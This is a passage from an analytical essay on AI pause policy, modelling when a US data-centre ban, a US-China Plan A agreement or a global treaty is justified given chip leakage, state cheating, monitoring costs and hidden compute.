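Suppose the world makes 100 units of new computing a year, of which 78 go to the United States and 22 elsewhere. If foreign buyers doubled their purchases, they would take another 22 units, and the leakage rate ℓ would be 22/78, or 0.28. For ℓ to reach 0.4, they would have to install about 2.4 times as much as they would without the ban, and for ℓ to reach 1, about 4.5 times as much. Foreign buyers want the chips, but they would need power and buildings for them. The risk of leakage is greatest at the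 start of the ban, when chips ordered for unfinished American sites would have to go elsewhere.

The sign of ℓ depends largely on how strictly the export clause is enforced. Strict enforcement could make leakage negative, because it would also stop sales that happen now. If it blocked half of the 22 units that normally go abroad, ℓ would be −11/78, or −0.14. Other suppliers couldn't replace the blocked units soon, since Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026.

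### When relocated computing is more dangerous

So far, a unit of computing abroad has counted as no more and no less dangerous than a unit at home. Let h be the relative danger, meaning the risk from a relocated unit divided by the risk from the unit it replaces. Effective coverage becomes

g = s(1 − ℓh)(1 − d)

If risk is proportional to activity (k = 1) and nobody cheats (d = 0), the break-even probability is the reference 2% divided by (1 − ℓh). Assuming no cheating is reasonable here because large data centres are hard to hide and the bill would let the Energy Department inspect them. The thresholds below are illustrative.

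| Leakage rate ℓ | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 (export clause blocks half of foreign purchases) | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.28 (foreign purchases double) | 2.3% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 10% | none |
| 0.6 | 2.9% | 5.0% | none | none |

At a leakage rate (ℓ) of 0.4, doubling the relative danger of computing abroad (h) triples the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the ban, from 3.3% to 10%. At h = 2.5, the added danger abroad cancels the whole reduction at home, so no probability of catastrophe can justify the ban. A restriction backfires once ℓ exceeds 1/h. If relocated computing is four times as dangerous, that happens at any leakage rate above 25%. Curvature raises the thresholds in the middle of the table. With k = 2 and a US share of 78%, the 3.3% threshold rises to about 7% and the 10% threshold to about 64%.

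Nobody seems to have measured h either, and it probably depends on who uses the relocated computing. If an American company trains the same model in Alberta, with the same staff and safeguards, h is close to 1. h would be higher if the foreign site were easier to break into, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. It would also be higher if the chips went to a developer that tests its models less carefully or works under weaker rules.

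Delay lowers h, because a data centre that opens two years later gives safety researchers two more years to prepare. A smaller site may also be less dangerous per unit of computing if its owner can't train the most capable models there. But ℓ already includes the loss of computing itself, so h shouldn't include it too.

A few dangerous users can matter more than the total amount that moves. Suppose ℓ is 0.4, with 0.3 from American companies working abroad at h = 1 and 0.1 from chips sold to careless rivals at h = 4. Then ℓh is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and the threshold is 6.7%. If the export clause stopped only the sales to rivals, the threshold would fall to 2.9%, although three-quarters of the leakage would remain.

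### Why the length of the ban matters

Leakage should start low and rise, because foreign data centres take time to build. Suppose none of the stopped construction reappears abroad in the first two years, and 60% of it does in every later year. The table compares two cases for what Americans would have built without the ban: the same amount each year, or an amount that grows 3.3-fold annually, like recent world capacity. Both cases assume the ban's cost and the risk it removes rise in proportion to the construction stopped.

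| Length of ban | Construction stopped each year | Average ℓ | Threshold, h = 1 | Threshold, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | either | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 years | constant | 0.20 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| 3 years | growing | 0.43 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 4 years | constant | 0.30 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 4 years | growing | 0.55 | 4.4% | none |

At h = 2, each year of the ban after the second adds more danger abroad than it removes at home, because 0.6 × 2 is greater than 1. A three-year ban can still be better than no ban, but it is worse than a two-year one. Fast growth makes this happen sooner, because most of the construction a long ban prevents would have come in its final years.

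The bill has no end date, which probably raises leakage too. Companies that expect an open-ended ban have a reason to start foreign projects that take two years to finish, but they would have little reason to do so if they expected the ban to last only two years. Once they have built the sites, the computing stays abroad even if Congress lifts the ban. A fixed end date would weaken this incentive, though companies might then stockpile chips and install them as soon as the ban expired.

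### The case for the bill and the case against it

In a statement quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, the sponsors say the bill would "stop a global race". The figures partly support this. The United States receives most of the world's new AI computing, other countries can't quickly absorb the computing it gives up, and a working export clause would also slow those countries. Under these conditions, the threshold for justifying the ban is about 2% to 3%, below both survey medians for the risk from AI.

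The cost might also be less than the reference 1%. Lacalle puts AI investment at up to $725 billion this year. If Americans lost that amount every year for four years, the cost would be roughly $9,000 a person, or about 0.09% of the $10 million value of a life. Without leakage, and with r at 0.5, the break-even probability would be about 0.2%. But this estimate leaves out what the computing would have produced, which could be worth far more than the investment. The ban also stops data centres that would only have served customers, so it gives up more value than a pause on capability research.

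Opponents of the bill mostly object that it would help China. Senator John Fetterman said he refused "to help hand the lead in AI to China", and the Free Beacon calls the bill unilateral disarmament. Lacalle accepts that the United States has far more computing but argues that how fast each country adds it matters more. China has received less than a seventh as much new AI computing as the United States since 2022. If American capacity stood still and China's kept growing at 146% a year, the Chinese government figure Lacalle quotes, China would catch up in roughly two years or a little more. A government that counts the resulting strategic loss as 4% of its stake has to multiply every threshold in the tables by five, so even the 2.8% case rises to about 14%.

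However, China's growth rate depends partly on foreign chips, and the bill would cut off legal sales of them. China would take longer to catch up if the export clause held and Congress also closed the rental market. If neither happened, the United States would have stopped building data centres while its rivals kept adding computing, some of it with chips that American companies had meant to use.

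## Two powers agree to pause and each may cheat

A government that worries about falling behind can try to persuade its rival to stop at the same time. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends such a deal between the United States and China, called Plan A. Its scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, but the two governments delay it until 2040. They sign an agreement in 2029, let AI advance slowly under a shared limit, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart five years later.

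The deal is meant to work even if neither side trusts the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. Plan A estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

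Signing the deal reduces a country's risk of a catastrophe in a race, but its rival may secretly continue developing AI and gain control. The calculations so far have included this strategic loss as a flat 4% of a country's stake. In a two-power agreement the loss decides the result, so it needs its own model.

### Gan's agreement game

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that each choose to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control of the strategic outcome is worth another 4. In a catastrophe, both countries lose everything. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of the control, so it has 1 + 2 = 3 to lose. If only one advances, it takes all the control and has 5 to lose, while the other has only its survival, worth 1. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

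Gan also assumes that advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The table shows what a country can expect on average.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does, so without an agreement both advance and get 1.0 each. Both would prefer a joint pause, which would give them 2.5 each. Monitoring could get them out of this prisoner's dilemma.

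All of these values are inputs that Gan chose. He says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

### A break-even probability with cheating

Gan assumes that a pause saves a country 0.6 in development costs, so a country in his game would sign even if AI carried no risk, as long as the chance of undetected cheating was below 30%. But companies develop AI because they expect to earn more than they spend. The thresholds below therefore assume that a country loses 1% of the stake by pausing, or 0.03 out of 3, as in the reference example. They are illustrative calculations, not Gan's results.

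Let p be the probability of catastrophe if both countries race, and keep Gan's ratio of 1 : 2 : 4, so that the risk is p/2 if one country advances and p/4 if neither does. Let x be the chance that the rival cheats unnoticed. A country that signs then has three values to compare:

- If both race, it expects 3(1 − p).
- If both pause, it expects 3(1 − p/4), less the 0.03.
- If it pauses and the rival cheats unnoticed, it expects 1 − p/2, less the 0.03.

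Signing breaks even when the average of the last two, weighted by 1 − x and x, equals the first. Solving for p gives

p* = (0.03 + 2x)/(2.25 + 0.25x)

If the rival is certain to comply, the threshold is 1.3%. It rises to 10% if x is 0.1, 27% if x is 0.3 and 43% if x is 0.5. If x is 1, the country is in effect pausing alone, and the threshold is 81%.

In this range the threshold stays close to x, so as a rule of thumb, a country with these values should sign if a catastrophe in a race is at least as likely as undetected cheating. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, the survey median, could tolerate a 4% chance of undetected cheating, and one that puts it at 10% could tolerate a 10% chance.

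### How much of the threshold is strategic loss

The 81% comes almost entirely from the value of control. In the next table, Z is the value of control when survival is worth 1, and pausing itself still gives up 1% of the stake. A country that pauses alone loses two-thirds of its stake if Z is 4, a third if Z is 1, and about 9% if Z is 0.2.

| Chance of unnoticed cheating (x) | Z = 4 | Z = 1 | Z = 0.2 | Z = 0 |
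|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5.8% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 27% | 15% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 25% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 (pausing alone) | 81% | 52% | 19% | 2.0% |

If a government places no value on control, cheating barely matters, because a pause by one country still halves the risk. Pausing alone then has the same 2% threshold as the reference example. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a treaty if one cares more about who ends up in control.

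From a global point of view, the strategic loss cancels out because one country gains whatever control the other gives up. Adding up both countries' payoffs in the game gives a threshold of 1% for a pause that only one of them keeps. This is lower than the 1.3% for a mutual pause because only one country bears the other losses from pausing. This sum treats control as equally valuable in either country's hands, and a government that expects its rival to use that control to harm others would disagree.

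Pausing alone looks very different in Gan's simulation of a one-year pause. Under first-arrival closure, the leader's pause cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both countries cuts it only slightly more, to 27%. The rival's participation hardly matters because the simulation counts only catastrophes and the leader is still ahead after pausing for 12 months.

The simulation also gives reason to doubt that the strategic loss would be large. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing, the follower overtakes the leader. But after the leader restarts, it still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead. Losing the lead temporarily would deprive the leader of control only if the follower could use its advantage in that time, for example to build weapons or attack the leader's computers. A leader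 that expects only the finish to matter should use a Z much lower than 4.

### How long a mutual pause should last

In Gan's calibration, a country that pauses alone for more than about a year is overtaken, but two countries can pause together for longer. The table shows the risk that remains when both keep the agreement and the first arrival ends the danger. The last column is an illustrative calculation of how likely a catastrophe must be to justify adding the final 12 months, if every year of pausing loses another 1% of the stake.

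| Length of mutual pause | Risk of catastrophe | Threshold for the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27% | 1.2% |
| 24 months | 7% | 6.4% |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 30% |
| 48 months | 1.5% | over 80% |

The first year of a pause removes about 80% of the cumulative hazard and the second removes another 15%. Little risk remains after that, so a government needs to be very pessimistic about AI to want a third or fourth year.

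If the danger from each country instead lasts until that country completes its transition, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%. At a cost of 2% of the stake, the threshold is then about 3%. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower, which still has to complete its transition.

Slower technology also makes long pauses more useful. When Gan stretches the full-speed transition from 18 months to 36, the risk under first-arrival closure is 87% in a race, 26% after a two-year mutual pause and 10% after a three-year one. The follower causes most of the risk that remains after the three-year pause. If the agreement also obliges the follower to match the leader's safety research, that risk falls to 1.5%. Negotiators who expect a slow transition should therefore consider what the two countries do during the pause as well as its length.

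### What would deter a rival from cheating

So far x has been a given number, but it depends on whether the rival tries to cheat and whether anyone notices in time. The two are connected, because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

In Gan's game, monitoring turns up a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. The paused country has w months in which it can still respond by restarting, so the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The cheat gets 1.0 if there is a finding in time and both countries race, and 3.2 otherwise. Complying is worth 2.5. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating worth about the same as complying, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

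Such weak monitoring can hold an agreement together because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over complying, while a failed one loses 1.5. But if the rival cheats anyway, because it has misjudged the odds or values control more than Gan assumes, it succeeds 68% of the time.

The 32% also depends on a 40% race risk and on the money that pausing saves. The next table replaces that saving with the 1% cost and shows how high the chance of discovery would then have to be. These calculations are also illustrative.

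| Risk if both race | Z = 4 | Z = 1 | Z = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 92% | 76% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 52% |
| 20% | 80% | 65% | 23% |
| 40% | 60% | 38% | none needed |

When the race risk is 40%, removing Gan's savings raises the required chance of discovery from 32% to 60%. At the risks that most surveyed researchers give, the required chance is above 90% unless control is worth much less than Gan supposes. It is so high because a country that thinks a race is fairly safe loses little when inspectors catch it cheating and the race resumes.

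A harsher penalty would help deter cheating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the penalty in Plan A, "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted messages allowing them to. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it could destroy the data centres. Suppose a cheat that is discovered loses all of its control instead of half. With a race risk of 10% and Z at 4, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating falls from 90% to 49%. This assumes that the cheat can't destroy its rival's data centres in return.

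Monitoring also protects a country whose rival is undeterred. Let d be the chance that the rival cheats, so that x is d multiplied by the chance that nobody notices in time. A cheat that is noticed leads back to the race, where the pause has achieved nothing but has still cost 0.03. The break-even probability becomes

p* = (0.03 + 2x)/(2.25(1 − d) + 2.5x)

If d is 0.2 and nobody notices the cheating, the threshold is 19%. It falls to 14% if the chance of discovery is 32%, and to 3.8% if the chance is 90%. Good monitoring can therefore justify an agreement with a rival that has a one-in-five chance of breaking it.

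### When the threat to restart isn't believable

Discovery deters cheating only if the other country would restart in response. Restarting recovers half of the control, but it also doubles the risk by turning a race by one country into a race by two. With the 1% cost, a country prefers to restart only if the race risk is below 81%. This is also the threshold for pausing alone, because in both cases the country chooses between pausing while its rival advances and joining the race.

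Extreme danger can undermine an agreement to pause. If a race is almost certain to end in catastrophe, a responsible country would keep pausing even after it discovered cheating, and a less responsible rival could exploit this by cheating.

Gan finds the same problem when he runs the game with the scenario's own risks, which are 80% for a race and 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to race to be credible, but the countries can then sustain cooperation only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the agreement's benefit is too small to justify monitoring beyond the first few days.

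### Why the agreement weakens as computing grows

Monitoring burdens both countries, and neither will accept a burden greater than its gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example, each gains 1.5 (2.5 minus 1.0) and monitoring imposes a burden of 27m on each, where m is the number of findings a month. They will therefore accept at most 0.056 findings a month. Deterring cheating requires at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the window in months. At the start of the pause, the window is the follower's catch-up time of 12 months, so the minimum is 0.032. Cooperation is possible because this is below the maximum both countries will accept.

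The window shrinks as the pause continues. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, doubling their stock every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more computing power and overtakes sooner. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if it starts after one year and to 5.7 months if it starts after two. A shorter window requires more frequent findings, which cost more.

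At month 18, adequate monitoring reduces each country's payoff from pausing by 1.46, to 1.04, barely more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. By month 24, monitoring reduces the payoff by 1.80, to 0.70, so both countries would refuse it. Monitoring stops being worthwhile when the follower's catch-up time reaches 6.9 months, in month 18.9.

The visible gap between the two countries doesn't change during this time, so a government that watches only the gap would miss the danger.

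The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on Gan's inputs. At half the monitoring cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, near the end of the planned pause, and at double the cost it can't begin. Cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its development, or if the stock of chips doubles every three months instead of every six. It ends later, in month 25.5, if both countries are committed to the same safety research. Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, so in Gan's model it would need much better terms than his main example has.

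One such term is a limit on the number of chips. The follower's window changes as computing power grows, so it would stay at 12 months if both countries stopped adding chips. A joint ban on new data centres by the two largest users of computing would therefore keep their agreement enforceable for longer.

A follower catches up sooner when it is more like the leader. One that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it doesn't need to copy. No agreement could start between such countries at Gan's monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost. A leader that wanted a durable agreement would therefore have a reason to sign while its rival still depended on copying.

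### How expensive monitoring would be

Gan's monitoring is very expensive compared with the other costs in these calculations. Deterring cheating at the start of the pause costs each country 0.86, or 29% of its stake. Adding this to the 1% cost of pausing would raise the break-even probability of catastrophe from 1.3% to about 40%, even if the rival never cheated.

Equipment would probably cost far less than that. In *Part III* of a study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used. They think countries could tolerate a design that raised the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the hardware cost. Ten percent of this year's AI investment of up to $725 billion is about $220 for each American, or 0.002% of the $10 million value of a life. Inspectors, secure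 buildings and lost secrecy would add to this, but equipment alone would have almost no effect on the threshold.

If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, a window of only three weeks would be enough in his example. The limits on an agreement would then be technical and political. Gan notes one of them, citing Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. His monitoring cost covers only resources and excludes this security risk.

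### Hidden chips and banned software

Under Plan A, 1.5% of existing chips could remain hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason the agreement isn't meant to last several decades. Treaties also collapse, and better chips and methods could one day let a small laboratory train a dangerous system.

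Gan's square-root rule for research output gives a similar answer, since 1.5% of the chips would produce about 12% of the normal output. If the hidden stock never grew, the project would need about 12 years to match a full-speed program's first year of progress, or about 8 years if it used all its chips for research instead of the usual half. But if the hidden stock grew as fast as Gan's, doubling every six months, the 12 years would shrink to about three, so controlling new chips is more important than finding the last old ones.

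These are rough figures. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the plan's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A country could also cheat openly by leaving the agreement and using everything it built while the agreement was in force. Forethought compares the computing power and software that accumulate during a slowdown to dry tinder. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a defector could gain a large advantage almost instantly by using software techniques that the deal had banned. As computing power and software accumulate, more companies and countries would also be able to start a dangerously fast advance.

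How much this matters depends on the danger without a deal. If a race has a 99% chance of causing extinction, a faster race can hardly be worse. If the risk without a deal is 10%, because scarce computing power keeps progress slow, a collapsed agreement could raise it a great deal. In the break-even formula, p/2 would then understate the risk after one country breaks out, and the threshold would be higher than the table gives. The weapons that threaten each side's data centres are meant to prevent this, so the plan depends heavily on them.

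### The odds that make cheating worthwhile

Aarne and Petrie approach the problem from the cheat's side and ask how confident a country must be of winning before it breaks an agreement. They set the value of mutual compliance at 1 and the value of winning a race safely at U. Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Once a country discovers cheating, both race without restrictions. If P is the first cheat's chance of winning that race, and p is again the probability of catastrophe in a race, complying is better when

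U × (1 − p) × P < 1

With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, cheating is better than complying only if P is above 0.74, or odds of about 3 to 1 in the cheat's favor. If U were 2, P would only need to be above 0.56. The result therefore depends mostly on U, as it does on the value of control in Gan's game. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. U could be as high as 10 if countries valued each extra share of the world's territory and resources equally, and would be close to 1 if they cared mainly about keeping what they have.

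Solving the inequality for risk also shows how dangerous a race must be for cheating not to be worthwhile. With U at 1.5, the required risk is about 5% if the cheater has a 70% chance of winning, 17% at 80%, 26% at 90% and 33% if it is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie's text says the risk must exceed 1/U in that last case, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U.) Faster detection lowers these thresholds because it gives the cheater a smaller head start.

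The same numbers apply when the leading country decides whether to sign at all. A country with an 80% chance of winning an open race should refuse an equal agreement unless the race carries at least a 17% risk of catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker country could offer concessions to persuade the stronger one to sign.

They acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other humans than to an uncontrolled AI, so valuing both outcomes at 0 makes cheating look less attractive than it is. Gan's game avoids this problem because the loser keeps its survival value.

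Hardware can detect cheating or physically prevent it, and each approach has a weakness. If chips only report how a country uses them, a cheat can switch all of its computing to forbidden work as soon as the agreement fails. If chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a country that bypasses the lock gains a large advantage over rivals whose chips are still locked. Inspectors would therefore have to check the chips for tampering. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 that a factory had secretly altered.

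### Four situations between a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before countries choose to pause without any monitoring. A country that races gains speed but accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses takes no such risk but is less likely to win. If two countries are equally matched and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

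Their main variable is the severity of a catastrophe. When the loser gets nothing, severity is how much worse a catastrophe is than losing safely, divided by how much better winning is than losing. The ranges in the table are illustrative calculations from their formulas that assume little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the last column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both powers make the same choice.

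| Situation | What the countries do | Severity, equal rivals | Severity, clear leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | – |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | – | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and control a value of 4, so a catastrophe has a severity of 1/4 in this table, and both countries race. If control were worth as much as survival, the severity would be 1 and they would still race. If control were worth 0.2, the severity would be 5. Equal rivals would then be in the Trust situation, while a clear leader and a laggard would both pause without an agreement.

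Two other changes make pausing easier. If technological uncertainty doubles, racing gives less of an advantage, and the limits for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser gets 30% of what the winner gets, the same limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the gains from AI could therefore partly replace inspections.

A cautious leader should worry about subversion, in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause for safety even if its rival races, and the rival takes advantage of the pause. A larger lead doesn't solve this problem, because it also makes the rival more desperate.

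Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as very damaging, which would move the world towards the lower rows of the table. They cite expert letters, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is good evidence of concern but weak evidence of severity in their sense, which also depends on how much governments care about control, because a government can become both more afraid of AI and more determined to control it.

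### If nobody can rule out cheating

Critics of a pause often argue that countries will always have a reason to cheat, so a country that stops gives up the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which said a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to a plan by Alibaba's chief executive to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

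The critics are right about countries that can't monitor each other. Without monitoring, advancing is the better choice in Gan's game whatever the rival does, and if control is worth 4, cheating is the better choice at every level of risk. But the critics would be wrong to conclude that an agreement needs certainty. At a race risk of 40%, a country with these values should accept a 46% chance of undetected cheating. At a race risk of 5%, it should accept only a 4% chance, which makes the critics' position much stronger. Their conclusion therefore depends on a low estimate of the danger or a high value of control, and they should defend those assumptions directly.

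Undetected cheating also matters only if the cheater gains enough from it. A secret project with a small, fixed stock of chips might need years to gain that much, and a follower that got ahead for a while might still finish second. But x covers only cheating that the other country fails to notice. If inspectors find something suspicious and the two governments argue about it for six months, the cheating country may have won by the time they finish.

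This makes the missing parts of Plan A important. A critical essay also titled *AI 2040* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computing but not how they would make decisions together. Someone has to decide whether an odd pattern in a data centre is a violation. Gan's game assumes that every finding is true and public. If there were false alarms, two countries that were both complying could end up racing.

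They would also have to agree on who benefits. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

The models support both parts of this objection. A leader with an 80% chance of winning accepts equality only at a much higher risk of catastrophe than an evenly matched country does. In Gan's model, when the leader gets 60% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, so cooperation ends in month 2.9 instead of month 18.9.

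Even a deal that meets all of these conditions may not happen. In Gan's game, racing is still a stable outcome when monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too.

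## A treaty that nearly every country joins

An agreement between the United States and China leaves every other country free to continue developing AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that without global enforcement such an agreement would probably gain a couple of years before the next country caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and have drafted a treaty for the whole world. In October 2026, a second group published a plan that would act on the factories that make AI chips.

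### The draft agreement and the hardwired pause

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many, so developers have already exceeded the proposed limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The agreement would also ban research that advances general-purpose AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models.

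The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and other countries would join over time. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have constant physical access to the sites until the chips themselves could verify how their owners use them.

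Countries that joined could get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then sanctions, and finally any other means members chose to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They want it to last until researchers have a multi-year record of solving safety problems, which could take decades.

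The October plan is called a hardwired pause. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) explains that factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Governments would monitor the older chips and gradually retire them.

Two of Krueger's co-authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, gave more details in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The pause would last about ten years. The United States and China would both have to take part, and Fithian and Holliday assume each wants to pause if it can verify that the other has. Governments would find existing chips through sales and tax records, and check that their owners weren't using them for training. Fithian thinks other countries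 could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

Krueger says the plan would work without "tanking the U.S. economy" because companies could keep selling AI services. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen write in Mint that a pause could turn today's leading developers into privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

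A treaty can be very expensive and still pass the break-even test if the risk is high. Scher and colleagues use a 10% chance of extinction as their example. If the treaty halves that risk, it is worth 5% of the official value of a life, or $500,000, to each American. Spread over 20 years, this is about 29% of today's GDP per head each year. If people value protection from extinction at only a tenth of the official rate, as Chevalier's asteroid figures suggest, the most the treaty could cost each year and still break even is 2.9%.

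### Why a few suppliers matter more than most countries

The supply of AI chips has other bottlenecks besides TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a single German firm makes the mirrors for those machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, adds that only three firms make the special memory AI chips need. It concludes that governments could halt production entirely, and that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

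The Netherlands has little frontier AI development, so its signature adds almost nothing to the participation share s. But if it stops selling chipmaking machines to countries outside the treaty, it lowers the leakage rate ℓ for everyone.

The next table shows how much this could matter. The United States and China together have an s of nearly 0.9, based on the Epoch AI estimates used for the data-centre ban. The leakage rates and the 10% cheating rate are assumptions, and all the results are illustrative.

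| Members | s | ℓ | d | Activity stopped (g) | Threshold, k = 1 | Threshold, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China, chips available to others | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| US and China, suppliers refuse outsiders | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 89% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Every country | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 90% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

With the suppliers' help, two countries stop almost as much activity as a universal treaty would. The universal treaty's thresholds are slightly higher only because more countries bear its cost. Scher and colleagues' agreement would begin in the second row and is meant to reach the third, while the hardwired pause could stay in the second.

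This advantage may not last. China already makes the second-best type of printing machine, though it still buys components abroad. If China left the treaty after ten years, it might need foreign suppliers much less. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that some factories make both AI chips and phone chips, so inspectors would have to confirm that the remaining production wasn't for AI.

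### Chips that nobody declares

Krueger writes that governments could find more than 99.9% of existing chips, compared with 98.5% in Plan A. As a share of activity, the missing 0.1% is negligible even at a high curvature. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, because one secret project could be enough. If the world's stock equalled 20 million H100s, hiding 0.1% would leave 20,000 undetected, and hiding 1.5% would leave 300,000.

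*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post by researchers who compared eight proposals, suggests that enforcement probably fails below around 10,000 H100s, or below a higher number if the owner actively hides them. A pause would therefore be enforceable only while a dangerous training run needs more chips than that.

According to Fithian, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A secret cluster of 10,000 similar chips would need about four years to repeat that training with the same methods.

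Better methods would shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about two years, and one that needs a million would need only 10,000 in about four. The 100,000-chip run would stay detectable for ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than 26% a year.

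Scher and colleagues restrict research for this reason. Their limit of 16 chips would otherwise soon become too loose, since after two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 do now. The hardwired pause relies on controlling chips, and Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge in Mint that its length depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Efficiency gains would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but they would have to slow a great deal for the pause to last a decade.

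A hidden cluster can be useful even if it is too small to train a frontier model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could develop better methods in secret and then use them in its large, monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research. These checks wouldn't help if the country also did the training in secret.

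### One cheater among many signatories

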